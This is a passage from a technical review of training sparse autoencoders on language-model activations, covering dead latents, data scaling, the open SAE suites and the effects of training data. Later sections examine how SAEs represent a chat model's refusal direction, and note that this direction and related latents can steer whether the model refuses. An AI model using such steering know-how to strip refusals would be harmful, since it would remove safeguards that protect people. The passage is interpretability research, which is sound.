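These losses may be hard to avoid by training the same way for longer. Once the common concepts have latents, the remaining latents must learn rarer concepts, which appear in fewer examples. A latent that does not fire gets no gradient, so these remaining latents are the most likely to die. This could explain why the share of dead latents rose with width, though Templeton and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They expected better training methods to reduce that share, and Gao and colleagues soon kept far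 more latents alive in a dictionary of similar scale for GPT-4.

More text of the same kind gives every concept more examples but does not change how common each concept is relative to the others. If the number of live latents is the limit, common concepts still get latents before rare ones. Text in which a rare concept appears more often can improve its chance of getting a latent, which is one reason to train SAEs on narrow corpora such as medical notes.

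At this scale, the 10-million-token rule can also count useful latents as dead. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of being counted as dead, and one that fires once in 12 million has about a 43% chance. Some of the 22 million "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may have been rare but useful. Most latents probably fire more often than their concept appears, which makes this error less likely. For example, many of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's weak activations are on text unrelated to the bridge.

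If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data to get a latent, as Templeton and colleagues suggest may be the case, the data an SAE needs grows in proportion to the number of concepts. The SAE's width must grow with that number too, and compute depends on both data and width, so compute grows with the square of the number of concepts. Learning ten times as many concepts would take about a hundred times the compute, even if no latents died.

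In July 2024, Anthropic's Chris Olah estimated that Claude might have at least a hundred times as many features as the largest dictionary had found. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. By the calculation above, finding that many features would take about 10,000 times the compute. Olah said these rare features might be the "dark matter" of neural networks and thought many might be impossible to find without a breakthrough.

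### Do the same latents appear in a wider dictionary?

A wider dictionary should at least keep the concepts that a narrower one found, perhaps split into finer parts. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (June 2024), the interpretability researcher Robert Huben tested this using the lists of safety-related latents that Anthropic had published with the study. For each of the 22 latents listed from the 1-million dictionary, he looked for a related one among those listed from the 34-million dictionary.

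Huben found matches for 7 of the 22. For example, a latent for biological weapons had a close counterpart, but he found none for uranium enrichment, phishing attacks or political revolution. He took this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features, and worried that finding an important feature might depend on the random seed.

The 15 unmatched latents are weak evidence that the larger dictionary lacked counterparts for them. Anthropic's lists included only a selection of latents, and Huben could not search the other 34 million. One commenter put 80% odds on finding counterparts for at least some of the 15 in the full dictionary. Huben agreed that the lists might be incomplete, though he wondered how Anthropic had come up with such neatly matched pairs. If the counterparts were missing, rarity would be a poor explanation, because political revolution and betrayal are common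 subjects and the larger dictionary had more than eleven times as many live latents.

The matches also depend on judgment, because Huben compared short descriptions of the latents, not their directions or the texts on which they fire. He paired a latent for people planning terrorist attacks with one for bomb-making and terrorist tactics, a match that a stricter reader might reject. The two dictionaries also differed in both width and random starting weights, so even a complete search could not show that the starting weights caused a latent to be missing.

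## GPT-4: how many tokens a large dictionary needs

In June 2024, a month after Anthropic's Sonnet study, OpenAI released a similar study of GPT-4, which later appeared at ICLR 2025. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, about five times as much data as Anthropic had used on its one-layer transformer. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million live ones. The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million live latents, even though it was twice as large.

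The activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The team also trained many smaller SAEs on GPT-4 and GPT-2 small to find out how reconstruction error and the amount of training data needed depend on dictionary width.

### Two ways to decide how long to train

One approach is to fix a compute budget and look for the width and training length that give the lowest error. Templeton and colleagues chose the settings for their largest Sonnet dictionary this way. Gao and colleagues measured error relative to always predicting the average activation vector, so their normalised error is one minus the explained variance. On GPT-4, the lowest error for a compute budget $C$ was about

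$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Ten times the compute removes about 18% of the error above 0.09.

This method comes from language model training, where it makes sense because people want the model's predictions. With an SAE, people want the latents, and reconstruction is only a means of training them. A wider dictionary has more directions available, so it reaches a low error more easily. Stopping at the best error for the budget can therefore favour a wide dictionary whose latents are poorly trained. Gao and colleagues call the approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs.

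The alternative is to train each SAE to convergence, when its error has almost stopped falling. This gives the best reconstruction the training method can reach at that width, regardless of how much compute it takes. Gao and colleagues thought the ideal training budget would lie somewhere between the two.

The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about four times lower for training to convergence than for a fixed compute budget. The highest rate at which training still converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary with 100 times as many latents needs a rate about ten times lower.

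### How the number of tokens grows with width

In one set of runs, with 2,048 to 65,536 latents, convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the number of latents and the learning rate. Gao and colleagues found across their experiments that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents.

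For GPT-4, an SAE with ten times as many latents therefore needs $10^{0.65}$, or about 4.5, times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per latent falls to 45% of the original. An SAE with a thousand times as many latents needs about 89 times as many tokens, and the number per latent falls to 9% of the original.

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires, so a more useful number is how often that happens. A TopK SAE trained on $T$ tokens has exactly $k$ active latents per token, which gives $Tk$ firings in total. Spread over $n$ latents, the average is

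$$\text{firings per latent} = \frac{Tk}{n}.$$

If $k$ is fixed and $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$, this average falls as $n^{-0.35}$. Gao and colleagues conclude that the trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. Eventually, the number of tokens must grow almost in proportion to the number of latents.

The team does not know where the break comes, and it could be far away. At this rate, the dictionary must become about 720 times as wide before the average number of firings drops tenfold. The exponents are also rough, because convergence time depends on the learning rate and the team tried only a few widely spaced rates. This made the GPT-4 fits especially noisy.

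The 16-million-latent SAE does not show how many tokens a dictionary of its size needs, because the team did not have enough compute to train it to convergence. If a dictionary with 65,536 latents converges after 4 billion tokens, then by the $n^{0.65}$ rule one with 16 million would need about 140 billion, or three and a half times what the GPT-4 run used.

A test with known concepts gives more direct evidence that a dictionary this large needs a lot of data. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a language or the phrase "social security", and found the single latent that best predicted each answer. In the largest SAE, latents matching these concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. The scores kept improving during training, although the SAE never saw the labels.

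The number of tokens needed also depends on the layer. On GPT-2 small, SAEs for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge, so a token budget that is enough for one layer may be too small for another.

### What a wider dictionary gains

For GPT-4 SAEs trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that combines the number of latents with the number that fire per token:

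$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

For $k = 32$, this simplifies to about

$$L(n) = 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}.$$

A dictionary with 131,072 latents would have a normalised error of about 0.42, and one ten times as wide would have 0.35. The error would stay above 0.20 however wide the dictionary was. With $k = 128$, this limit is 0.18, and the error falls faster as the dictionary grows. The formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation vector.

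The minimum error surprised the team, because a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything perfectly. They suspect that part of each activation vector is noise, with no structure for a dictionary to learn. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random numbers. Doubling the number of latents lowered the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. This supports their explanation but does not show how much of a real activation vector is noise.

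Larger language models also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. The number of training tokens that is enough for a small model may therefore be too low for a large one, even at the same layer depth.

### AuxK step by step

More tokens do not help a latent that never fires. With 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent fires about 150 times in 10 million tokens, so a latent that counts as dead under Gao and colleagues' rule is far less active than average. Most latents fire less often than the mean, and a few fire very often.

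With 16 million latents and the same $k$, each latent fires only about 20 times on average, so the rule is stricter for a wider dictionary.

AuxK retrains dead latents in six steps:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. For each activation vector $x$, compute the normal reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Find the 512 flagged latents with the largest pre-activations on this input.
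4. Multiply their values by their decoder directions and add the results to get $\hat{e}$, an estimate of the residual.
5. Compute the auxiliary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$.
6. Add 1/32 of this loss to the main reconstruction loss and update the weights.

The team used 512 for GPT-2 small. For other models, they chose a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector. They found that training was not very sensitive to this number or to the weight of 1/32.

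The small example at the start had three decoder directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that $k = 1$ and only the third latent is alive. For $x = (3.5, 4)$, its value is 5.3 and the reconstruction is (3.18, 4.24), which leaves a residual of (0.32, −0.24). The main loss gives the two dead latents no gradient, but the AuxK loss gives them one because it measures the error between their combined output and the residual. Training adjusts their weights to reduce this error. If a dead latent's value becomes large enough to enter the top $k$, the latent fires and starts to learn from the main loss as well.

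Anthropic's ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute, but AuxK adds only about 10%, because the SAE has already computed every latent's pre-activation to find the top $k$.

At large scale, the AuxK calculation occasionally produced an invalid number. The team set the auxiliary loss to zero when this happened, to keep it from ruining the run. AuxK can also fail when many latents are dead before training begins, as happens with the protein models AlphaFold 3 and ESM3.

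### Starting the encoder and decoder in the same direction

Gao and colleagues' other main remedy was tied initialization, which Anthropic had also adopted in April 2024. Each latent starts with a random decoder direction and an encoder direction that matches it, and the two can then change independently during training.

This probably helps because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. If a latent's encoder and decoder start in unrelated directions, it detects one direction and writes another. Its output often makes the reconstruction worse, so training tends to make it fire less. With tied initialization, the latent adds back part of what it detected, so its output is useful from the first step.

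On GPT-2 small, tied initialization substantially lowered the error of a dictionary with about 131,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues found this initialization important for avoiding dead latents in their benchmark SAEs.

### How much the two remedies helped

Gao and colleagues compared two remedies for dead latents, AuxK and tied initialization, on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. With neither remedy, up to 90% of the latents died. Because a TopK SAE always uses $k$ latents per token, the remaining 10% fired about ten times as often as they would have if none had died. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents rose sharply early on and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to the combination.

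Only 7% of latents were dead in the largest SAE, so most latents can stay alive even in a very wide dictionary. The drop from 90% to 7% does not measure the effect of the remedies, because the two figures come from different language models and the largest SAE's dictionary is eight times as wide. Dead latents tended to revive as training went on, so the share might have fallen below 7% if the team had been able to continue the run.

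Other methods also limited dead latents, at least in narrower dictionaries. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and resampled dead latents four times. These SAEs generally had as few dead latents as the TopK ones or fewer, even though training went through the same 6.4 billion tokens eight times. Anthropic's earlier warning about repeated data may therefore not apply to a dataset this large. Gao and colleagues also noticed that lowering the learning rate late in training reduced dead latents, though they did not study this systematically.

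The TopK SAEs also had no separate cluster of extremely rare latents like the one in Anthropic's one-layer study. AuxK may be part of the reason, because it retrains any latent that fires less than about once in 10 million tokens. Revived latents lower the dead count but may not be useful. On Llama 3.1 8B's attention outputs, some of them point in directions where the data hardly vary.

### Token budgets of the open suites

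OpenAI released its code and its GPT-2 small SAEs, but few researchers can afford to train large dictionaries. Many rely on public suites, which cover many layers of one model family. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used between 5 and 9 billion tokens of educational web text for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The table compares some of these SAEs with the GPT-4 one:

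| Studied model | Latents | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma 2 | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| Gemma 2 | 524,288 | 8 billion | 15,000 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65,536 | 5 billion | 76,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16,384 | 7 billion | 427,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 9 billion | 137,000 |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 |

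The widest Gemma 2 dictionaries have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. Under the rule for GPT-4, they should have had about 15 times as many, or 60 billion. If that rule holds for Gemma 2, either training stopped well short of convergence for the widest SAEs or the narrowest got more data than they needed.

The Gemma Scope team chose how much data to train on, so its budgets don't establish how much an SAE needs. Shu and colleagues cite those budgets as evidence that wide dictionaries need immense amounts of data to perform well, but testing this would require training the same dictionary on less data and measuring any loss in performance.

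The Qwen3-1.7B SAEs show why this is hard to judge from released suites. On attention outputs, dictionaries with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than those with about 16,000. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the wider ones split stable features into finer, less reliable parts. But both widths were each trained on 5 billion tokens, so the wider dictionaries had only a quarter as many tokens per latent, which could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require runs on more data.

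### Storing activations or computing them again

Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In that model, a token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation vector at one layer takes about 8,000. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens would take about 60 tebibytes for each layer and site. The equivalent figure for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was about 100 tebibytes, partly because Lieberum and colleagues stored each number at twice the precision.

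Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs trained so quickly that a single run on that model had to read more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Several training jobs at the same site therefore shared one data stream.

*Llama Scope* instead computed activations during training, with a buffer that the language model refills as the SAE uses it up. This method can train an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B with a single A100 GPU, but the language model must process the text again for each new SAE at the same site. Saving activations is therefore better for trying many widths and sparsity levels, while recomputing them is better for a group with little storage.

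### Dead latents in the open suites

The *Llama Scope* SAEs have about 32,000 or 131,000 latents and use TopK without AuxK. He, Shu and colleagues report that dead latents were rarely a problem. They aimed for about 10% of latents to be silent over 100,000 tokens and accepted a higher share in wider dictionaries.

Gao and colleagues used a window 100 times as long for GPT-4, so their 7% is not comparable with this 10%. With $k = 50$, the average *Llama Scope* latent fires about 150 times in 100,000 tokens in the narrower dictionaries and about 38 times in the wider ones. Many of the latents that did not fire may fire only rarely, and fewer would count as dead over 10 million tokens.

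To keep latents active, the team started training with $k = 4{,}096$, the length of Llama's activation vector, and gradually lowered it to 50 over the first tenth of training. Almost every latent then fired at least once per million tokens throughout training. With $k$ fixed at 50 from the start, some latents did not begin to fire until about a third of the way through. Both runs ended with the same error, but the one that lowered $k$ gradually reached it sooner. This suggests that keeping latents active early can save tokens even when it does not reduce the final error.

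*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with about 32,000 to 131,000 latents per SAE. The team used AuxK with Gao and colleagues' weight of 1/32 and reported a negligible number of dead latents in almost all released SAEs. They also removed activation vectors with extremely large values, which came mostly from the first token of a text and made training less stable. Both methods seem to work at these widths, but the suites offer little evidence about dictionaries with tens of millions of latents.

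### Reusing trained SAEs

A new SAE can start from the weights of an existing one. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each chat version, they started from the SAE for the matching base model and continued training on conversations. They report that training converged faster this way. The two dictionaries also stayed comparable, since most latents did not need to be learned again.

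They used the same idea for crosscoders, which are SAEs that cover several layers at once and take much more compute to train. Latents from the SAEs for individual layers often include near-duplicates, so instead of combining them all, the team went through the layers in order and skipped any latent that closely matched one they had already chosen. After training, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values, which suggests that the SAEs for individual layers had already learned much of what the crosscoder needed.

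Shu and colleagues describe another way to reduce the total training required, in which one SAE covers a group of neighbouring layers. This reduces the number of SAEs a full suite needs, but not the number of tokens each one needs.

Another group of methods limits the most compute-intensive part of training to a small share of the tokens. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations. End-to-end training also trains it to preserve the language model's predictions, which requires running the rest of the language model forwards and backwards on every training token. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen compared full end-to-end training on 500 million tokens with a version that used it only for the last 25 million. Both versions used the same total number of tokens, so the second reduced compute but not data. McDougall and colleagues adopted this kind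 of short final phase for some of the Gemma 3 SAEs.

### Training on fewer tokens

Some claims of data efficiency depend on which tokens researchers count. Vafaii and colleagues' method matched much more heavily trained SAEs on a test of concept detection. They also ran experiments in which they trained the dictionary on about 50 million tokens. Some of these used whitened activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The team computed the rescaling from 500 million tokens, ten times as many as they used to train the dictionary. This step is much simpler than training an SAE, but the language model still has to process all of those tokens.

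Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested more directly how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens and keeping the width and other settings the same. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came close to those trained on 500 million on reconstruction, and those trained on 25 or 50 million came even closer.

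This result is weaker than it sounds because the team measured reconstruction by loss recovered, which tends to be high on the residual stream. But other tests also showed little benefit from more data. The best single latent for a known concept detected it about as well in the SAEs trained on less data as in those trained on more. Automated interpretability scores sometimes rose with more data and sometimes fell.

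The latents changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller run with one in the 500-million-token SAE, maximizing the total similarity between paired directions. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. An SAE trained on little data can therefore reconstruct activations well with a dictionary largely different from that of an SAE trained on more. A second run on 500 million tokens would probably not match the first completely either, since the random seed also affects which latents an SAE learns.

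Ghosh and colleagues proved that training on a fixed random fraction of the data eventually gives the same dictionary as training on all of it, as the total amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible dictionary and that this dictionary is unique except for the order of its latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data does not determine which one training finds.

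The results for small numbers of tokens may not carry over to very wide dictionaries. With 16,384 latents and $k = 80$, each latent fires about 24,000 times on average over 5 million tokens. A dictionary with 16 million latents would need about 5 billion tokens to reach the same average.

The 5-million-token runs also used more than 5 million tokens of text. The language model processed the full stream of text, and the SAE trained on a random 1% of the activations in each buffer. These activations came from many more documents than 5 million consecutive tokens would have. This sampling reduces the computation needed to train the SAE, but reducing the language model's computation requires processing less text, which might give a less varied sample.

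Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were as different as possible from those already chosen. With the same source text and number of tokens, this method gave higher automated interpretability scores than random selection in 79% of comparisons. Random selection gave better reconstruction, because it kept common and rare kinds of activation in their original proportions.

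## A small Qwen chat model: web text against chat transcripts

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, varied the kind of training text and kept the amount fixed, whereas Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount. They trained two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile, the mostly web-based collection that Anthropic had used for its one-layer model, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with various chatbots.

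The two SAEs otherwise had identical settings. Both were standard ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained using Anthropic's April 2024 method. Each was trained on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, over 400 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues also applied the chat format to both datasets, presenting each Pile passage as a user message. The Pile SAE's training data therefore included the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, but mostly after ordinary text rather than requests.

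They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys | LmSys | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | LmSys | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| LmSys | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each SAE reconstructed the kind of text it was trained on better than the other SAE did, and used fewer latents. The largest increase in the model's prediction loss was 0.62, from the chat-trained SAE on the Pile, which was more than twice the Pile SAE's increase on the same text. On chat data, the Pile SAE raised the loss by 0.50 and the chat-trained SAE raised it by 0.39. Each test used only 20 samples of 2,048 tokens, so small differences mean little, but the gaps in explained variance were about 6 and 7 percentage points.

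For comparison, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of about the same width on Llama 3.1 8B activations from web text. Using 640 million tokens instead of 128 million raised explained variance from 66.1% to 68.0%. The comparison is rough because the language models and SAE types differ, but at this width, changing the text seems to matter more than using five times as much.

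### The refusal direction as a known target

Average reconstruction scores cannot show whether an SAE has a latent for a particular concept. Testing for one requires a concept known to be present in the model, which SAE researchers rarely have. Kissane and colleagues used the "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues had described earlier in 2024. It is a single direction in a chat model's residual stream that controls whether the model refuses a request.

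To find it, Kissane and colleagues gave the model 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They recorded the activation vector at the last token of each formatted prompt, just before the model would reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} x_j^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64} x_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next, such as its topic, and leaves what separates the two groups.

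This direction is a useful target because researchers can compute it without an SAE and it has a known effect on the model's behaviour. A good dictionary should be able to express it with a few interpretable latents. The direction need not match a single feature, because an average difference could combine several things, such as recognising harm and preparing to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that refusal does not look simple in models' outward behaviour.

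To see how an SAE represents the direction, Kissane and colleagues replaced every activation vector with its reconstruction and took the same difference. The decoder's bias cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \mu_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, scaled to length one, and $\mu_i$ is the latent's average value on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. The chat-trained SAE's version was much closer to the true refusal direction, both in angle and in squared error.

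### How many latents it takes

An accurate reconstruction can still use too many latents to interpret. In the small example used earlier, suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4). A dictionary containing (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it exactly with one latent, while a dictionary containing only (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two. With one latent, the second dictionary's closest reconstruction is (0, 4), which leaves a squared error of 9, or 36% of the direction's squared length of 25.

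Kissane and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the real dictionaries. They ranked the latents by the size of $\mu_i$, kept the top $k$, and fitted new coefficients to bring the sum as close as possible to the true direction. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat-trained SAE.

The three top-ranked latents in the chat-trained SAE were also clearly connected to refusal. Two fired on the formatting markers after a harmful request, and one of these often fired when the request was sexual. The third fired on the markers after a harmless instruction and had a negative coefficient. In the Pile SAE, the top latent fired on formatting markers, often at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Only the third, which fired after harmless instructions, had an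 obvious role. Kissane and colleagues call these interpretations shallow. They also looked for examples only in LmSys data, which may have made the Pile latents harder to interpret.

The Pile SAE latent closest to the refusal direction did relate to harm, but it often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in a request. Kissane and colleagues think this is because text about harm is fairly common in the Pile, while harmful instructions are much rarer. This fits the Claude 3 Sonnet result that common concepts get latents before rare ones. Harmful instructions are more common in chat transcripts, so a dictionary of the same size can include a latent for them.

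The latent closest to the refusal direction in the chat-trained SAE was also more effective than its Pile counterpart at steering the model's refusals.

Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on only the users' instructions from LmSys. It reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the Pile SAE and did better on many of the other tests, although it was trained on only 100 million tokens, a quarter as many. This may not hold for other features, because the refusal direction comes entirely from instructions. Learning the features that the model uses while writing a reply might require training on the chatbots' replies as well.

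### Base or chat model, web or chat data

The SAE trained on chat data could have done well because of the text itself, or because chat text works well with a chat model in particular. To separate the effects of text and model, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, the model before chat training. One used the Pile and the other LmSys, with the same tokens, formatting and settings as before. They then had four SAEs, one for each combination of base or chat model and web or chat data, and tested all four on the chat model's refusal direction.

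For capturing the refusal direction, the training text mattered more than the model that supplied the activations. The most informative comparison is between the two mismatched SAEs, one trained on the base model with chat data and the other on the chat model with the Pile, which is almost entirely general text. The base-model SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully and had a latent closer to it than any in the other SAE, even though its training included no activations from the chat model.

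The evidence comes from one small model and standard ReLU SAEs. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination, and the random seed alone can change which latents an SAE learns. The seed seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as one latent against more than 32, but without repeat runs it is unclear how stable the ranking of the two mismatched SAEs is. A wider SAE might also have learned refusal latents from the Pile. Kissane and colleagues suggested testing this on the wider Gemma Scope SAEs.

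Gemma 2 2B had shown some sign of the same problem. Before the Qwen experiments, Krzyzanowski had found that its refusal direction was spread over many latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, which had also been trained on general text.

### A harder test on Gemma 2 9B

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried chat data on a much larger model. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on general text presented as user messages, as was Kissane and colleagues' Pile SAE. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported training new SAEs on conversations, either from scratch or starting from the existing ones. They tested how well a few latents could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data.

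Training on conversations improved the results, as in the Qwen study, but closed only about half the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar disguises. A detector using about 20 SAE latents could fit its training examples but did noticeably worse on the new ones.

Part of the remaining gap may come from information that SAEs fail to capture, since a linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations. Although more relevant text had helped up to a point, adding the requests used to train the detectors to the SAE's own training data made no significant difference, given how much SAE results vary between runs. The team cited these results, along with negative findings from other groups, when it decided to give less priority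 to SAE research.

### The earlier finding that SAEs transfer

Four months before the dataset study, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, always using the Pile, and then put each base model's SAE into the corresponding chat model. If it worked there, researchers would not need to train a new SAE for every fine-tuned model.

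The table compares the two SAEs on each chat model, using Pile text:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 126 | 60.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat model | 27 | 76.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base model | 18 | 59.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 60 | 79.1% | 99.4% |
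| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 219 | −1,499% | 25.3% |

Transfer worked on Mistral and Qwen when judged by the model's predictions, and the base SAE even did slightly better than the chat SAE on Qwen. But explained variance fell by 8 points on Mistral and 17 on Qwen. The Qwen base SAE also used fewer latents, which may account for part of the drop. The 17-point fall is larger than the 6 or 7 points that the same chat model's SAEs lost on unfamiliar text, so the claim that text matters more than the model holds for reconstructing the refusal direction but not on every measure.

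Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE's reconstructions were far worse than always outputting the average activation. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat versions. Even for Mistral and Qwen, they had to leave out activations with extremely large values, because a base SAE could not reconstruct these in the chat model. These were fewer than 1% of activations and came mostly from the start-of-text token and line breaks.

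Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem with large values by continuing to train the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for training a new SAE. With no activations left out, the fine-tuned SAE explained 65% of the variance using 86 latents per token, while the new SAE explained 69% using 101. They did not check whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were as easy to interpret.

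*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* later found that transfer varied with the model and the kind of fine-tuning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which produces text by filling in masked tokens. SAEs trained on the base version worked well in the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest one.

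In the transfer study, both the base and the chat SAE reconstructed Mistral's activations worse on requests and on the chat model's replies than on the Pile, which hinted at the later dataset result. Kissane and colleagues suggested that SAEs might benefit from some training on instructions.

### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of text and model more widely. They used the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and studied three layers in each. At every layer, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens of general text. They tested each SAE first on the base model with general text, then on the base model with LmSys conversations, and finally on the chat model with those conversations.

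The switch to conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and the switch to the chat model added another 2–3%. The change of text therefore mattered more than the change of model here too, for reconstruction in general and not only for refusal. Reconstruction by the Qwen2.5 SAEs worsened very little at either step, probably because the base models had already seen many conversations in pretraining.

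One explanation for successful transfer is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this is incomplete. They ran the same text through both versions of each model and picked out the tokens on which the two activation vectors differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then measured two things on these tokens:

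- The first compares the base SAE's squared error on the chat activation with the squared distance between the two activations. The ratio was 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE described the chat activation better than the base activation did.
- The second is the overlap between the latents that fired in the two models, divided by the number that fired in either. This was only 0.1 to 0.5, so the same token often activated different latents after fine-tuning.

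They call this feature drift. On their account, fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts activate and how they combine, and adds few new ones.

Low overlap could also mean that the base SAE handles unfamiliar activations badly. Galichin and colleagues reject this explanation because the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations only slightly worse on average. But that average covers all tokens, not just the ones that changed most, and an error of up to 70% of the change leaves much of the change unexplained. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) relies on similar reasoning for Gemma 3 1B, keeping the SAE fixed and treating any change in its latents as a real change in the model. Fixing the SAE rules out changes in the dictionary, but the SAE can still reconstruct activations poorly when they differ from its training data.

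Refusal is a more specific test, because base models do not reliably decline harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues used the base SAE for Gemma 2 2B to select the 64 latents whose values rose most on harmful requests in the chat model. A combination of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction and could influence the chat model's refusals. The 64 latents selected in the same way from the base model's activations reached only 0.34 and had much less influence. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets.

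Latents that the SAE learned from the base model therefore took on a role in refusal after fine-tuning. Some of the difference between the two sets may come from formatting, because the base model received the requests without the chat model's markers.

A cosine similarity of 0.51 is still a poor match. The smallest relative error for a direction with cosine similarity $c$ is $1 - c^2$, so these 64 latents leave about 74% of the refusal direction unexplained. The fit allowed only positive coefficients, so latents that fire on harmless requests could not contribute. Even so, the result resembles the one on Qwen, where a dictionary trained on general text needed dozens of latents to represent refusal.

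### Do these findings conflict?

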